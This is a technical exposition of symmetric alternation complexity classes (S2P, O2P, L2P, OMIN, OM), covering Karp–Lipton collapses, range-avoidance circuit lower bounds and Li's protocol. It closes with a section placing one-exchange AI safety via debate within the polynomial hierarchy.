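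The certificates have polynomial length, but for d above 1 the verifier needs more than polynomial time, so the result does not give a collapse to S2P. It is still open whether the assumption collapses the hierarchy to its second level when d is above 1. Ben Daniel shows that a polynomial-time search of this kind exists exactly when SAT has small circuits, and the same protocol then gives another proof of Sengupta's collapse.

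## Making certificates depend only on the input's length

In Sengupta's protocol, the yes-prover can prepare its message before seeing the input. A correct circuit for SAT handles every formula of a given length, so one circuit wins on all yes-instances of length n. The no-prover cannot do this, because its string s₀ has to make the formula for one particular input unsatisfiable. Chakaravarthy and Roy found in 2006 that if SAT has small circuits, the no-prover can prepare its message in advance too. The polynomial hierarchy then collapses to O2P, a subclass of S2P.

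### One pair of certificates for each length

A certificate is input-oblivious if it may depend on the input's length but not on the input itself. A problem is in O2P if it has a one-exchange protocol with input-oblivious certificates. For every length n, a single yes-certificate yₙ must be irrefutable on all yes-instances of length n, and a single no-certificate zₙ on all no-instances of length n.

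Every problem in O2P has small circuits, because we can build yₙ and zₙ into a circuit that computes P(x,yₙ,zₙ). On a yes-instance, yₙ beats every string, including zₙ, so the circuit outputs 1. On a no-instance, zₙ beats every string, including yₙ, so it outputs 0. We need to know both strings to build this circuit, but the verifier in an O2P protocol needs only one good string, from the prover who is right.

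O2P contains BPP, because the protocol with lists of coin sequences needs only a slightly longer list. With 100 coins, a random list of 100 yes-strings fails on a given yes-instance with probability below 10^−200. There are about 10^30 inputs of 100 bits, so some list works for every yes-instance of that length. The no-prover sends 10,101 strings instead of 10,001. A random list of that length fails on a given no-instance with probability below 2^−101, so some list works for every 100-bit no-instance.

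Sengupta's protocol becomes input-oblivious if the no-prover sends a circuit D that, given any no-instance x, outputs an s for which φ(x,s) is unsatisfiable. The verifier computes s = D(x) and checks whether the yes-prover's circuit C finds a satisfying assignment for φ(x,s). On a yes-instance, a correct C wins whatever D outputs. On a no-instance, no C can win against a correct D because φ(x,s) is unsatisfiable.

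It remains to show that D can have polynomial size. D finds s₀ one bit at a time by asking whether some s with a given prefix makes C fail on φ(x,s). This is an NP question, because C is small and running the search once confirms the failure. A second SAT circuit, for longer formulas, can therefore answer it, and D consists of C and this second circuit.

D can be far larger than C. In the earlier example, C had a million gates and the search evaluated about 100 million gates. The formula for the NP question about C therefore has at least 100 million bits. If SAT circuits for m-bit formulas have m² gates, D has at least 10^16 gates.

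### Why NP probably lies outside, and a problem that lies inside

S2P contains NP, but most researchers expect that O2P does not, because every problem in O2P has small circuits, so O2P could contain NP only if SAT had them too. The protocol for SAT in which the yes-prover sends a satisfying assignment is not input-oblivious, because formulas of the same length can have no satisfying assignment in common. For instance, no assignment satisfies both (a and not b) and (b and not a).

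ONP is the class of problems with an NP verifier that, for each n, accepts all yes-instances of length n with the same certificate and rejects every no-instance whatever the certificate. *Input-Oblivious Proof Systems and a Uniform Complexity Perspective on P/poly* (Goldreich and Meir, 2014) credits the class to Fortnow, Santhanam and Williams. O2P contains ONP because the O2P verifier can ignore the no-prover.

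*Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich, 2025) gives a natural problem in ONP. The input is three numbers n, m and c, and the question is whether we can colour the cells of an n × m grid with c colours so that no four cells of the same colour form the corners of a square. With two colours, a checkerboard fails on the 3 × 3 grid because the grid's four corners get the same colour, but changing the colour of one corner makes the colouring valid.

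The input consists of three blocks of ones separated by zeros, one block for each number, so there are few inputs of any given length. If the length is 102, the three numbers add up to 100, which leaves 4,851 possible inputs. None of their grids has more than 2,450 cells. The yes-prover can send a valid colouring for every input of that length that has one, and the verifier looks up the colouring for its own input and checks it.

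Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for this problem, even a randomized one, but it is probably not as hard as SAT. Stephen Mahaney proved that a problem with only polynomially many yes-instances of each length cannot be NP-hard unless P equals NP.

The trick of listing certificates does not extend to every S2P problem with few yes-instances, because the no-prover might need certificates for exponentially many no-instances. It does extend if an efficient algorithm can list polynomially many inputs that include all the yes-instances. The verifier then rejects any input not on the list, and each prover sends certificates for the listed inputs. Gajulapalli and colleagues point out that the exponential-time versions of the two classes are equal, because their certificates are long enough to have an entry for each of the 2^n inputs.

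### Answering a chain of queries in one exchange

An algorithm with an oracle can make a long chain of queries, each depending on earlier answers. In 2025 Hirsch and Volkovich proved that P^prO2P = O2P, which means that one exchange is enough to answer the whole chain if the oracle is a problem in prO2P, the promise version of O2P.

Suppose the algorithm runs for at most 1,000 steps, so no query is longer than 1,000 bits. Each prover sends 2,000 certificates, a yes-certificate and a no-certificate for each length. The verifier runs the algorithm. For each query, it takes the four certificates of the right length, two from each prover, and plays both yes-certificates against both no-certificates. It answers the query "yes" if either yes-certificate beats both no-certificates, and "no" otherwise.

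Suppose that one prover sends the correct certificates y and z for this length, and the other sends y′ and z′, which may be anything. The table shows the four results, with a question mark where the result could be 0 or 1:

| | y, on a yes-instance | y′, on a yes-instance | y, on a no-instance | y′, on a no-instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 |
| z′ | 1 | ? | ? | ? |

On a yes-instance, y beats both no-certificates, and on a no-instance, z beats both yes-certificates, so the verifier correctly answers every query that satisfies the promise without knowing which prover is honest. Queries that violate the promise may get either answer, and the algorithm's output must be correct whichever answers they get.

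The verifier has to compare certificates from the same prover as well as from different ones. Comparing only y with z′ and y′ with z is not enough, because a yes-instance and a no-instance can give the same results. On a yes-instance, y beats z′, but y′ may lose to z. On a no-instance, y′ loses to z, but y may beat z′ if z′ is worthless.

Chakaravarthy and Roy asked in 2011 whether the same result holds for S2P, and the question is still open. An S2P certificate may work for only one query, and after a query that breaks the promise, the honest prover cannot predict which queries will follow. The prover can send certificates for every possible query only if the chain is short, since ten queries in a row can branch into at most 1,023 different ones, but a hundred can branch into about 10^30. Hirsch and Volkovich note that the proof does work for S2P if the algorithm makes all its queries at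 once.

### Constructing the circuits

The certificates yₙ and zₙ give every O2P problem small circuits, but finding them means finding strings that work on exponentially many inputs. In November 2026 Hirsch and Volkovich showed that a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for approximate counting can construct circuits for any O2P problem, given only the input length n.

Their algorithm uses a game in which the input is part of one player's move. The first player names a pair of certificates (y,z). The second names an input x of length n, a no-certificate z′ and a yes-certificate y′. The first player wins if y beats z′ on x or z beats y′ on x. The pair (yₙ,zₙ) always wins, so the algorithm from the earlier section on approximate counting finds a short list of pairs that is collectively irrefutable.

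For any yes-instance x and any no-certificate z′, some yes-certificate on this list beats z′. If the second player names x, z′ and yₙ, some pair on the list wins against this move. That pair's no-certificate cannot beat yₙ, because yₙ is irrefutable on x, so its yes-certificate must beat z′.

On a no-instance, zₙ beats all the yes-certificates on the list. An input is therefore a no-instance exactly when some no-certificate beats the whole list. A second game of the same kind produces a short list of no-certificates that includes such a certificate for every no-instance. The final circuit runs the verifier on every pair of certificates from the two lists. For inputs of 100 bits and certificates of 64 bits, the lists have at most 1,069 and 685 members, so the circuit runs the verifier at most about 732,000 times.

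### Putting the collapses in order

In 2011 Chakaravarthy and Roy proved that if SAT has small circuits, the hierarchy also collapses to P^prMA, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an oracle for promise-MA. Since S2P lies in P^prAM, it was enough to replace the AM oracle with an MA oracle. When SAT has small circuits, an AM prover does not need to see the verifier's coins, because it can send a circuit that finds a valid proof for any coins whenever one exists. The verifier then tosses the coins, runs the circuit and checks the proof it produces. If no valid proof exists for those coins, no circuit can produce one.

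This collapse and the one to O2P seemed incomparable. P^prMA contains NP, which O2P probably does not, and nobody knew whether P^prMA was even contained in S2P. Hirsch and Volkovich settled this in 2025 with their proof that L2P, the class based on linear orders, contains P^prMA. The same proof gives the collapse to L2P. The collapse classes that contain NP now form a chain:

P^prMA ⊆ L2P ⊆ S2P ⊆ ZPP^NP.

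The circuit that replaces the AM prover's proofs depends only on the input's length. The collapse therefore reaches P^prOMA, where prOMA is the class of promise-MA problems with one proof for each input length. P^prOMA lies in P^prMA by definition, and Hirsch and Volkovich proved that it also lies in O2P.

The yes-prover sends the single proof that works for every yes-instance of a given length, and the no-prover sends a list of coin sequences. Suppose inputs have 100 bits, proofs have 1,000 bits, a valid proof always passes, and a false one passes with probability below 1/2. There are 2^1,100 pairs of an input and a proof, so by the union bound, some list of 1,101 coin sequences makes every false proof fail at least once, for every no-instance. This puts prOMA in prO2P. One exchange can answer a chain of prO2P queries, so P^prOMA is in O2P. The collapse to P^prOMA therefore implies both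 of Chakaravarthy and Roy's collapses.

### A linear order for each length

OMIN, defined by Hirsch, Volkovich and Ryan Williams, is the input-oblivious version of L2P. A problem is in OMIN if each length n has a polynomial-time computable linear order on strings, and a polynomial-time decoder can answer the question for every input x of length n from x and the smallest string in that order. OMIN lies in O2P because each prover can name a string and the verifier can give the smaller one to the decoder. A prover who names the smallest string in the order guarantees the correct answer on every input of that length.

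In November 2026 Hirsch and Volkovich proved that if SAT has small circuits, the hierarchy collapses to OMIN. The assumption implies that every problem in the hierarchy has small circuits. For a given problem, let Cₙ be the alphabetically first correct circuit of the allowed size for inputs of length n. Deciding whether the i-th bit of Cₙ is 1 is also a problem in the hierarchy, so the collapse to L2P gives a linear order whose smallest element begins with the answer. This problem involves only n and i, so the order does not depend on the input x.

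We can combine these orders into one as in the proof that L2P is closed under reductions. The elements are lists with one entry for each bit of Cₙ. The smallest list has the smallest element in every position, so the first bits of its entries are the bits of Cₙ. The decoder reads the circuit from them and runs it on x.

### Generator, tester and decoder

The three deepest collapses are now those to OMIN, P^prOMA and ZPP^ONP, and no containment is known between any two of these classes. ZPP^ONP is the class of problems that a zero-error randomized algorithm can solve with an ONP oracle. The collapse to it follows from the older collapse to ZPP^NP, because NP equals ONP if SAT has small circuits. One circuit that finds satisfying assignments then serves as the certificate for all satisfiable formulas of a given length.

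In the same paper, *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse*, Hirsch and Volkovich define a class called OM that lies inside all three, and prove a collapse to it. A problem in OM has three procedures:

1. The generator receives only the length n and computes an advice string with the help of an oracle.
2. The tester receives n and an advice string, but not the input. It must accept every string that the generator can produce. If it accepts a string, the decoder must be right on all inputs of length n when it uses that string.
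3. The decoder receives the input and the advice string and computes the answer in polynomial time.

The generator's oracle is a restricted kind of prOMA problem. For each length, a single proof passes on every input and coin sequence for which any proof passes. The tester may be hard to run, but its rejections are easy to verify, because a single refutation for each length works for every string the tester rejects.

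The collapse to OM starts from OMIN. The decoder is the same as before, and the advice string is the smallest string in the order for length n. Each bit of this string answers a question in the hierarchy. If SAT has small circuits, a polynomial-time algorithm with the same kind of oracle as the generator can compute these answers. The tester accepts a string only if nothing precedes it. The smallest string precedes all the others, so the tester needs only that string to refute any of them.

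Each of the three containments comes from a different way of running the generator:

- Running it with its own oracle and then running the decoder puts OM in P^prOMA.
- Replacing the oracle's coins with a pseudorandom list puts OM in OMIN. Every query then has a definite answer, so the generator always produces the same string.
- Tossing real coins and looking for proofs with an ONP oracle puts OM in ZPP^ONP. If the generator makes 1,000 queries, six coin sequences for each query keep the probability of any wrong answer below 1/4. The tester then checks the advice string, and the algorithm gives no answer if the tester rejects it.

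If SAT has small circuits, all the classes in this table equal the polynomial hierarchy:

| Class | How to solve its problems | Collapse known since | Lies inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPP^NP | Zero-error randomized algorithm with an NP oracle | 1990s | Σ2P and Π2P |
| S2P | One exchange between two provers | 2001 or earlier | ZPP^NP |
| O2P | One exchange with input-oblivious certificates | 2006 | S2P |
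| P^prMA | Deterministic algorithm with a promise-MA oracle | 2011 | L2P |
| L2P | Smallest element of an order that may depend on the input | 2025 | S2P |
| P^prOMA | As for P^prMA, but with one proof for each length | 2025 | P^prMA and O2P |
| ZPP^ONP | As for ZPP^NP, but with an ONP oracle | 2009 | L2P and O2P |
| OMIN | Smallest element of an order that depends only on the length | 2026 | L2P and O2P |
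| OM | Generator, tester and decoder | 2026 | OMIN, P^prOMA and ZPP^ONP |

The word "ultimate" in the title needs some qualification. Hirsch and Volkovich point out that one can easily construct an artificial collapse class inside the three deepest ones. An example is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve by querying problems that lie in both P^prOMA and ZPP^ONP and whose yes-instances are strings of ones. They justify OM by arguing that it comes from a natural model of computation.

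### Why the collapse stops short of P^NP

Cai cites an oracle from the 1980s relative to which NP problems have small circuits but the hierarchy is larger than P^NP, so no proof that works with any oracle can collapse the hierarchy to P^NP. Sengupta's proof works with any oracle, so relative to this one the hierarchy equals S2P, and S2P is larger than P^NP. Most steps in the proof of the collapse to OMIN also work with any oracle, but Hirsch and Volkovich advise checking the results the proof relies on before assuming that all of it does.

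The difference between OM and P^NP is that the generator's oracle in OM uses coins. *A note on input-oblivious unambiguous hierarchies* (Hirsch, 2026) studies P/OptP, in which the generator has an ordinary NP oracle. Take all records of the generator's run in which every "yes" comes with a satisfying assignment, and order them by their answers, with "yes" ranking above "no". The highest record contains no false answers, because its "yes" answers are certified, and if it had a false "no", changing the first one to a certified "yes" would give a higher record.

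The generator can therefore use the highest record as its advice string, taking the alphabetically last if several have the same answers. The tester accepts it because no other record ranks higher, and this record refutes all the others. So P/OptP lies in both OM and P^NP. If we require OM's tester to accept exactly one string for each length, the two classes differ only in that the generator's oracle in OM can check proofs with coins.

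If SAT has small circuits and the polynomial hierarchy equals P^NP, then the hierarchy also equals P/OptP. In that case, a P^NP algorithm can compute bit i of the circuit Cₙ from n and i, so a generator with an NP oracle can compute the whole circuit. Hirsch and Volkovich show that if SAT has small circuits and a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can count approximately, then the hierarchy collapses to P^NP.

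The oracle is not evidence that the theorem with P^NP is false without an oracle. If SAT has no small circuits, as most researchers believe, the theorem is true because its assumption is false. Some collapse theorems, such as the collapse of EXP to MA proved by László Babai, Fortnow and Carsten Lund, already have proofs that do not work with every oracle.

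## Proving that some problem in the class needs large circuits

The last two sections assumed that SAT has small circuits, which most researchers doubt. The collapse theorems still let us prove, without any unproven assumption, that for every exponent k, S2P contains a problem that no circuits of size n^k solve.

### The win-win argument

The argument starts from a problem somewhere in the polynomial hierarchy that needs large circuits. For inputs of n = 100 bits, a circuit with n² = 10,000 gates takes 320,000 bits to describe, at 32 bits per gate, so there are at most 2^320,000 such circuits. Each circuit produces one list of answers on the alphabetically first 320,001 inputs. There are 2^320,001 possible lists, so at least half of them come from no circuit of this size.

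Let H be the problem whose answers on those inputs form the alphabetically first missed list, and whose answer on every other input is no. No circuit with 10,000 gates solves H at length 100, and the same construction rules out circuits with n² gates at every large enough length n. H lies in the hierarchy because a polynomial-time algorithm can find the list one answer at a time. At each step, it uses a Σ2P oracle to check whether some list with a given beginning differs from the answers of every circuit of size n². Ravi Kannan proved in 1982 that the hierarchy contains such problems for every exponent in place of 2.

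There are now two cases:

- If SAT has no small circuits, it has none of size n² either, and SAT is in S2P.
- If SAT has small circuits, the hierarchy equals S2P, so H is in S2P.

In both cases S2P contains a problem that needs circuits larger than n². Nobody knows which case holds, so we cannot tell from the argument which problem is hard. SAT might have circuits of size n², and H might lie outside S2P. Gajulapalli and colleagues point out that before the recent work on range avoidance, nobody could prove even a slightly superlinear lower bound for any particular problem in S2P.

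### Why it stalls at half-exponential size

Most functions of n bits need circuits with about 2^n/n gates, and no function needs many more. One therefore hopes to find such a function in S2E, the exponential-time version of S2P, in which the certificates and the verifier's running time may grow like 2^(cn) for a constant c. The win-win argument falls far short of proving that one exists there.

Suppose we want a problem in exponential-time S2 that needs circuits of size f(n). If some problem solvable in exponential time needs them, we are done. Otherwise every problem solvable in exponential time has circuits of size f(n), and the provers can send these circuits as certificates of length about f(n) to replace an exponential-time computation. But constructing a hard problem means searching through all circuits of size f(n), which takes about 2^f(n) steps. This is exponential time for an input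 of length f(n), so the certificates have length about f(f(n)). The argument works only if f(f(n)) is at most exponential in n.

When n = 2^20, about a million, the function f(n) = 2^((log n)²) gives f(n) = 2^400 and f(f(n)) = 2^160,000, which is well below 2^n. For the same n, the function f(n) = 2^√n gives f(n) = 2^1,024 and f(f(n)) = 2^(2^512), which is far above 2^n. Researchers call this limit the half-exponential barrier, because f applied twice must stay below an exponential function.

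Kannan also claimed an exponential lower bound for the exponential-time version of Σ2P ∩ Π2P, but in 1999 Miltersen, Vinodchandran and Watanabe found a gap in the proof. The smallest class for which they could prove such a bound was exponential time with a Σ2P oracle, and no one proved it for a smaller class for more than twenty years.

The win-win argument also fails for O2P, because its first case needs a class that contains NP, which O2P probably does not.

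### Hard functions from strings that a circuit misses

The newer method replaces the two cases with a search problem called range avoidance. Given a circuit with more output bits than input bits, the task is to find a string that the circuit never outputs.

Proving a circuit lower bound is a special case of finding a string that a given circuit never outputs. A function of 20 bits has a truth table of 2^20 = 1,048,576 bits. A circuit with 30,000 gates can be described in 1,020,000 bits, at 34 bits per gate. One large circuit can read such a description and output the truth table of the circuit described. Its output is longer than its input, so it never outputs some strings, and each of these is the truth table of a function that no circuit with 30,000 gates computes.

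A lower bound needs a single problem, such as "Is bit x of the missed string 1?" If we guess strings and check them with an NP oracle, the string changes from run to run, so this question has no fixed answer. A one-round protocol avoids this if either prover can force the same output.

Lijie Chen, Shuichi Hirahara and Hanlin Ren found the first such protocol in 2023, in *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size*, but it works only at infinitely many input lengths. Zeyong Li's follow-up of the same title gives a simpler protocol that works at every length.

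### Li's protocol

We can assume the circuit f maps n bits to 2n bits, because Oliver Korten showed how to convert a solution for such circuits into one for circuits whose output is only one bit longer than their input. The conversion uses NP queries that a one-exchange protocol can handle.

The protocol simulates a search on a huge binary tree. The leaves list all 2n-bit strings in order, with half a string on each leaf. The search fills in the other nodes from the bottom up, giving each node the alphabetically first n-bit string that f maps to the concatenation of its two children's values. If no such string exists, the search stops, and that concatenation is a string that f misses. The search must stop somewhere because the leaves include every string that f misses.

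The order matters. Li's search finishes a node's left subtree, then its right subtree, and then the node itself. For a tiny example, let f map 0 to 00 and 1 to 01. The leaves hold 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the search goes like this:

| Step | Node | Values of its children | Value of the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above the first pair of leaves | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Above the second pair | 0, 1 | 1 |
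| 3 | Above the first two pairs | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Above the third pair | 1, 0 | none |

The output is 10. The string 11 would also be a correct solution, but this search never returns it.

With n = 64 the tree has 2^129 leaves, so a prover cannot send the whole search. It does not need to, because the top value of a finished subtree determines everything below it. Applying f to a node's value gives the values of its children. In the example, the bit 1 from step 3 expands to 0 and 1. The 0 then expands to 00 and the 1 to 01, which gives the first four leaves.

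When the search stops, the finished parts of the tree are the two subtrees below the stopping node and the subtrees that branch off to the left of the path to that node. With n = 64 there are at most 130 of these subtrees, so a record of the stopping position and the value at the top of each one takes at most about a kilobyte. Korten's version filled the tree level by level, and it could stop partway through a level with 2^127 separate values to record.

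Each prover sends such a record. If the two are identical, the verifier outputs the missed string they contain, and a malformed record loses. Otherwise the verifier looks for a node where they differ. If both records stop at the same node, they list the same subtrees, and at least one top value is different. If one record stops earlier, the verifier takes the node where it stops, because the other record has a value there. It then works downwards:

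1. At a leaf, the verifier knows the correct value, since the leaves simply list all the strings in order.
2. If both records have a value at the node and f maps the two values to the same pair, the smaller value is correct.
3. If one record stops at the node and the other record's value maps to the same two children, the record that stops is wrong.
4. In all other cases the records differ at one of the children, and the verifier moves to that child.

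With n = 64, this takes at most 129 moves, and the verifier outputs the missed string from the winning record. A correct record always wins, so either prover can force the same output by sending one.

In the example, a dishonest prover who wants the output to be 11 must claim a value for the node above the third pair. Suppose it claims 1. The honest record stops at that node with children 1 and 0, while f maps 1 to 01. The records therefore differ at the first of the two leaves, where the correct value is 1, and the honest record wins.

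Chen, Hirahara and Ren used Korten's order, which produces records too long to send. They work with a sequence of rapidly increasing lengths. If a small circuit describes the record at one length, the provers send that circuit. Otherwise the record is a string that no small circuit describes, and writing it on the leaves for the next length gives a shorter search than listing every string. Ignoring constants, the search takes about n^102 steps at n = 1,024, and the exponent at least halves with each new length, so it falls below 2 after six more lengths. The protocol must therefore succeed at some length in the sequence, but the verifier needs one bit of advice to know whether a given length is good.

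### Near-maximum bounds

Applying Li's protocol to the circuit that outputs truth tables gives a problem in exponential-time S2 that needs circuits of size at least 2^n/n at every large enough input length. By Cai's theorem, the same bound holds for zero-error randomized exponential time with an NP oracle. The bound also holds for the class in Kannan's flawed claim. The proof works relative to every oracle.

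The next class down is E^NP, the problems that a deterministic algorithm with an NP oracle can solve in 2^(cn) steps. According to Gajulapalli and colleagues, its best known lower bound on circuit size is only linear in n. A deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for range avoidance with an NP oracle would raise that bound to 2^n/n. Li's protocol and Cai's theorem already give a randomized version with a fixed output, so only the randomness remains to be removed. Chen, Hirahara and Ren expect this to require fundamentally new ideas.

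The method also depends on the circuit missing many strings. Korten and Pitassi studied how many it must miss, using a model in which depth-three circuits (three layers of "and" and "or" gates with any number of inputs) read a list of strings and must output one that is not on it. If the list has N entries and there are N + N/(log N)^c possible strings for some constant c, circuits of size about N^((log N)^d) are enough, for another constant d. If the list has N − 1 entries and there are N possible strings, the circuits need size exponential in a power of N. So no argument that treats f as a black box can extend Li's algorithm to that case.

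### An explicit problem in O2P

To bring the bounds down from exponential to polynomial time, Gajulapalli and colleagues shorten the truth table. For inputs of 100 bits and circuits with 10,000 gates, their circuit would read a 320,000-bit description and output the described circuit's answers on only the first 320,001 inputs. The construction of H uses the same map, but it takes the alphabetically first missed list, which seems to require a Σ2P oracle to find. The new problem instead uses the missed list that Li's protocol outputs.

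The circuit that the provers must avoid and the records they send depend only on the input's length. The problem is therefore in O2P, which the win-win argument could not show. For each exponent k, the same construction gives an explicit problem in O2P that no circuits of size n^k solve. Every O2P problem still has polynomial-size circuits, but the polynomial can differ from problem to problem. At length 100, a lookup table with 320,001 entries solves the problem above.

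### More time solves more problems

The same construction gives a time hierarchy theorem for O2P, which states that a slightly longer running time lets one-exchange protocols with input-oblivious certificates solve more problems. The usual proof of such a theorem lists all algorithms with a given time limit and builds a problem that none of them solves. That does not work for one-exchange protocols because nobody can list exactly the valid ones.

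Gajulapalli and colleagues avoid the list by using circuits. If a verifier runs for t steps, circuits of size about t log t with the two good certificates built in solve its problem. Their explicit construction gives a problem that can be solved in t^4 (log t)^9 steps but not by circuits of this size, so no t-step verifier solves it.

A second step reduces the exponent from 4 to anything above 1. Suppose, for example, that t^1.1 steps solved nothing that t steps could not. Padding the inputs with extra symbols shows that the same would hold for t^1.21 steps, then t^1.331, and so on. After fifteen rounds the exponent would pass 4.1, which contradicts the first result. This step does not produce an explicit problem.

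For S2P, such a theorem is known only for verifiers that receive one bit of advice. If SAT has small circuits, the argument for O2P also works for S2P, because every problem in S2P then has small circuits too. The case where SAT does not have small circuits is open.

### Smaller classes

For L2P, Korten and Pitassi use a similar tree to build a particular set of missed strings and define a linear order on them, so that finding the smallest element solves range avoidance. The exponential-time version of L2P therefore also contains a problem that needs circuits of size 2^n/n. Hirsch and Volkovich use their upper bound on L2P to extend this lower bound to exponential time with an oracle for approximate counting, where the best earlier bound was half-exponential.

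For each k, Gajulapalli and colleagues found explicit problems in both L2P and O2P that need circuits of size n^k. Hirsch, Volkovich and Williams went further and proved such bounds for OMIN. Hirsch and Volkovich know of no smaller class that has both these bounds and a Karp–Lipton collapse. OM is the deepest natural class for which they have a collapse, but they leave open whether, for every k, it contains a problem that needs circuits of size n^k.

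### How common the hard problems are

John Hitchcock showed in *Exponential-Size Circuit Complexity is Comeager in Symmetric Exponential Time* (2026) that problems needing large circuits are not rare exceptions in the class, in a sense he defines by an infinite game. Two players build a decision problem by writing down its answers for all inputs, in order of input length. They take turns, each adding as many answers as they like. The second player must use a strategy that a single-output one-exchange protocol can compute, and wins if the finished problem lies outside a given class. If some such strategy always wins, the given class is called meager, meaning negligibly small, and its complement is called comeager.

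The class of problems that circuits of size 2^n/n can solve is meager. Suppose the players have written 1,000 answers, which cover all inputs of up to 8 bits and 489 of the 512 inputs of 9 bits. The second player adds 23 "no" answers to complete length 9, then writes the truth table that Li's protocol outputs for length 10. By doing the same on every turn, the second player makes the problem hard for these circuits at infinitely many lengths, whatever the first player does.

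"Typical" is weaker here than it sounds, because typical problems are also trivial at infinitely many lengths. To see this, suppose the second player instead makes the answer no for every input of some length on each turn. Li's problem, by contrast, is hard at every large length. The corresponding question for measure, which is closer to asking about a problem chosen at random, is whether the problems with polynomial-size circuits have measure zero in exponential-time S2. Hitchcock leaves this open, and nobody knows the answer.

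## Working out what a one-exchange AI debate can settle

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training two copies of a model to argue in front of a weaker judge, normally a person, as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to some limit, and the judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's false statements.

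The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question. To find the most that debate could achieve, they replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. A debate is then a contest between two provers before a verifier, and its length determines which questions it can settle. Complexity theorists had studied such contests for decades. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace the setting to a 1981 paper on alternating Turing machines, and Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) already called the contests debates in *Probabilistic Debate Systems*.

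### From one speaker to many turns

Without debaters, a polynomial-time judge can settle the questions in P. If one debater makes a statement that the judge can check, the format reaches NP. If the other debater can then reply, it reaches Σ2P, because the debater arguing for yes wins exactly when some statement survives every reply. Each further turn adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy, and polynomially many turns reach PSPACE. The later post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* ranks other proposals for aligning AI by the class they reach under optimal play.

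By definition, a single simultaneous exchange that the debater who is right can always win is an S2P protocol with the provers renamed. Ghosh and Watrous state the corresponding fact for one-turn refereed games. Irving and colleagues do not give a complexity class for this kind of debate. They mention simultaneous statements only as a fix if speaking first or second turns out to be an advantage, and warn that such a game may be noisier or harder to learn.

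| Format | Questions it can settle |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | P |
| One debater makes one statement | NP for the yes-debater, coNP for the no-debater |
| Both make one statement simultaneously | S2P |
| The yes-debater speaks, then the no-debater | Σ2P |
| The no-debater speaks, then the yes-debater | Π2P |
| Polynomially many turns | PSPACE |

S2P contains both classes in the row above it and lies inside each of the two below it.

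In a turn-taking debate, one side always has a winning strategy, whatever rule the judge uses. We can find it by working backwards from the last turn, as in any finite game where the players see each other's moves. Any judge therefore defines a valid debate, though the truth doesn't necessarily win it. In a simultaneous exchange, neither side may have a winning strategy, because the judge's rule may amount to matching pennies.

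Irving and colleagues use the question of where to go on vacation as an example. If the judge can rank any two destinations and the rankings are consistent, one simultaneous exchange is enough. As in the earlier contest over a linear order, each debater names a destination, the judge picks the better one, and a debater who names the best destination cannot lose. But suppose the judge prefers Alaska to Bali, Bali to Hawaii and Hawaii to Alaska. Every destination then loses to another, so the second speaker always wins if the debaters take turns, and neither debater has a safe choice if they speak simultaneously.

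In the debate that Irving and colleagues describe, one debater proposes Bali, the other objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A single exchange has no reply, so the first debater has to mention expedited passports before hearing the objection, and has to answer every other possible objection in the same statement. S2P contains the questions for which a statement of polynomial length can always do this.

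When such a statement exists, the order of speaking does not affect who can win, so organisers could publish one debater's statement early. *Parallel approximation of non-interactive zero-sum quantum games* (2008) points out that the usual definition of S2P lets one prover see the other's message, which makes no sense for provers who send quantum states.

### Why one exchange probably falls short of PSPACE

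Suppose that every question in PSPACE had a valid one-exchange debate. PSPACE would then lie in S2P. But S2P lies in the polynomial hierarchy, which lies in PSPACE, so all three would be equal:

PSPACE ⊆ S2P ⊆ Σ2P ⊆ PH ⊆ PSPACE,

where PH is the polynomial hierarchy. By Cai's theorem, a randomized algorithm that asks NP questions could then work out perfect play in any board game with a polynomial limit on its length. Most complexity theorists consider this very unlikely, but nobody can rule it out, because nobody has even proved that P differs from PSPACE.

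If one exchange could settle everything that even a two-turn debate can, S2P would contain Σ2P, and the whole hierarchy would equal S2P, as in Sengupta's collapse. So if the hierarchy does not collapse to its second level, letting one debater reply allows a debate to settle more questions.

Irving and colleagues describe a more concrete case, a debate about exactly how many primes there are up to some large number. Suppose the number is 2^40. One debater states the total and the counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. After 40 such steps the dispute is about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and test whether that number is prime.

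The same debate works for counting the satisfying assignments of a formula, with the range split by the value of one variable at a time. Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for whether a formula has at least a given number of satisfying assignments can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. S2P contains every problem that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with S2P oracles. If one simultaneous exchange could settle these counting questions, the hierarchy would therefore equal S2P. Approximate counting, by contrast, is powerful enough to decide every problem in S2P.

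A second simultaneous exchange removes some of the limits. The judge can ignore what the no-debater says in the first exchange and what the yes-debater says in the second, which leaves an ordinary two-turn debate. With polynomially many exchanges, the same trick lets the debate decide every problem in PSPACE.

### Writing out every reply in advance

Some questions have the form "Is there an a such that for every b there is a c that passes a quick check H(a,b,c)?", where a, b and c might be 40 bits each. In a turn-taking debate, the yes-debater states a, the no-debater answers with b, and the yes-debater answers with c, for a total of 120 bits.

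In a single exchange, the yes-debater has to choose c without knowing b. The obvious solution is to send a together with a table that gives a reply c for each of the 2^40 possible values of b. The no-debater likewise sends a table with a reply b for each possible a. The judge reads a, looks up b in the no-debater's table, looks up c in the yes-debater's table, and runs the check. The debater who is right always wins, so this is a correct one-exchange debate. But each table has

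2^40 × 40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^13 bits,

or about 5.5 terabytes. The judge still looks at only 120 of the bits in the statements. What rules out this format is the length of the statements, which grows exponentially with the size of b.

If b had only 10 bits, the yes-debater could send all 1,024 replies in about 5 kilobytes, and the judge could check each one without an opponent. If a small circuit could compute a suitable c from b, the yes-debater could send that circuit instead of a table of replies, as in Sengupta's protocol.

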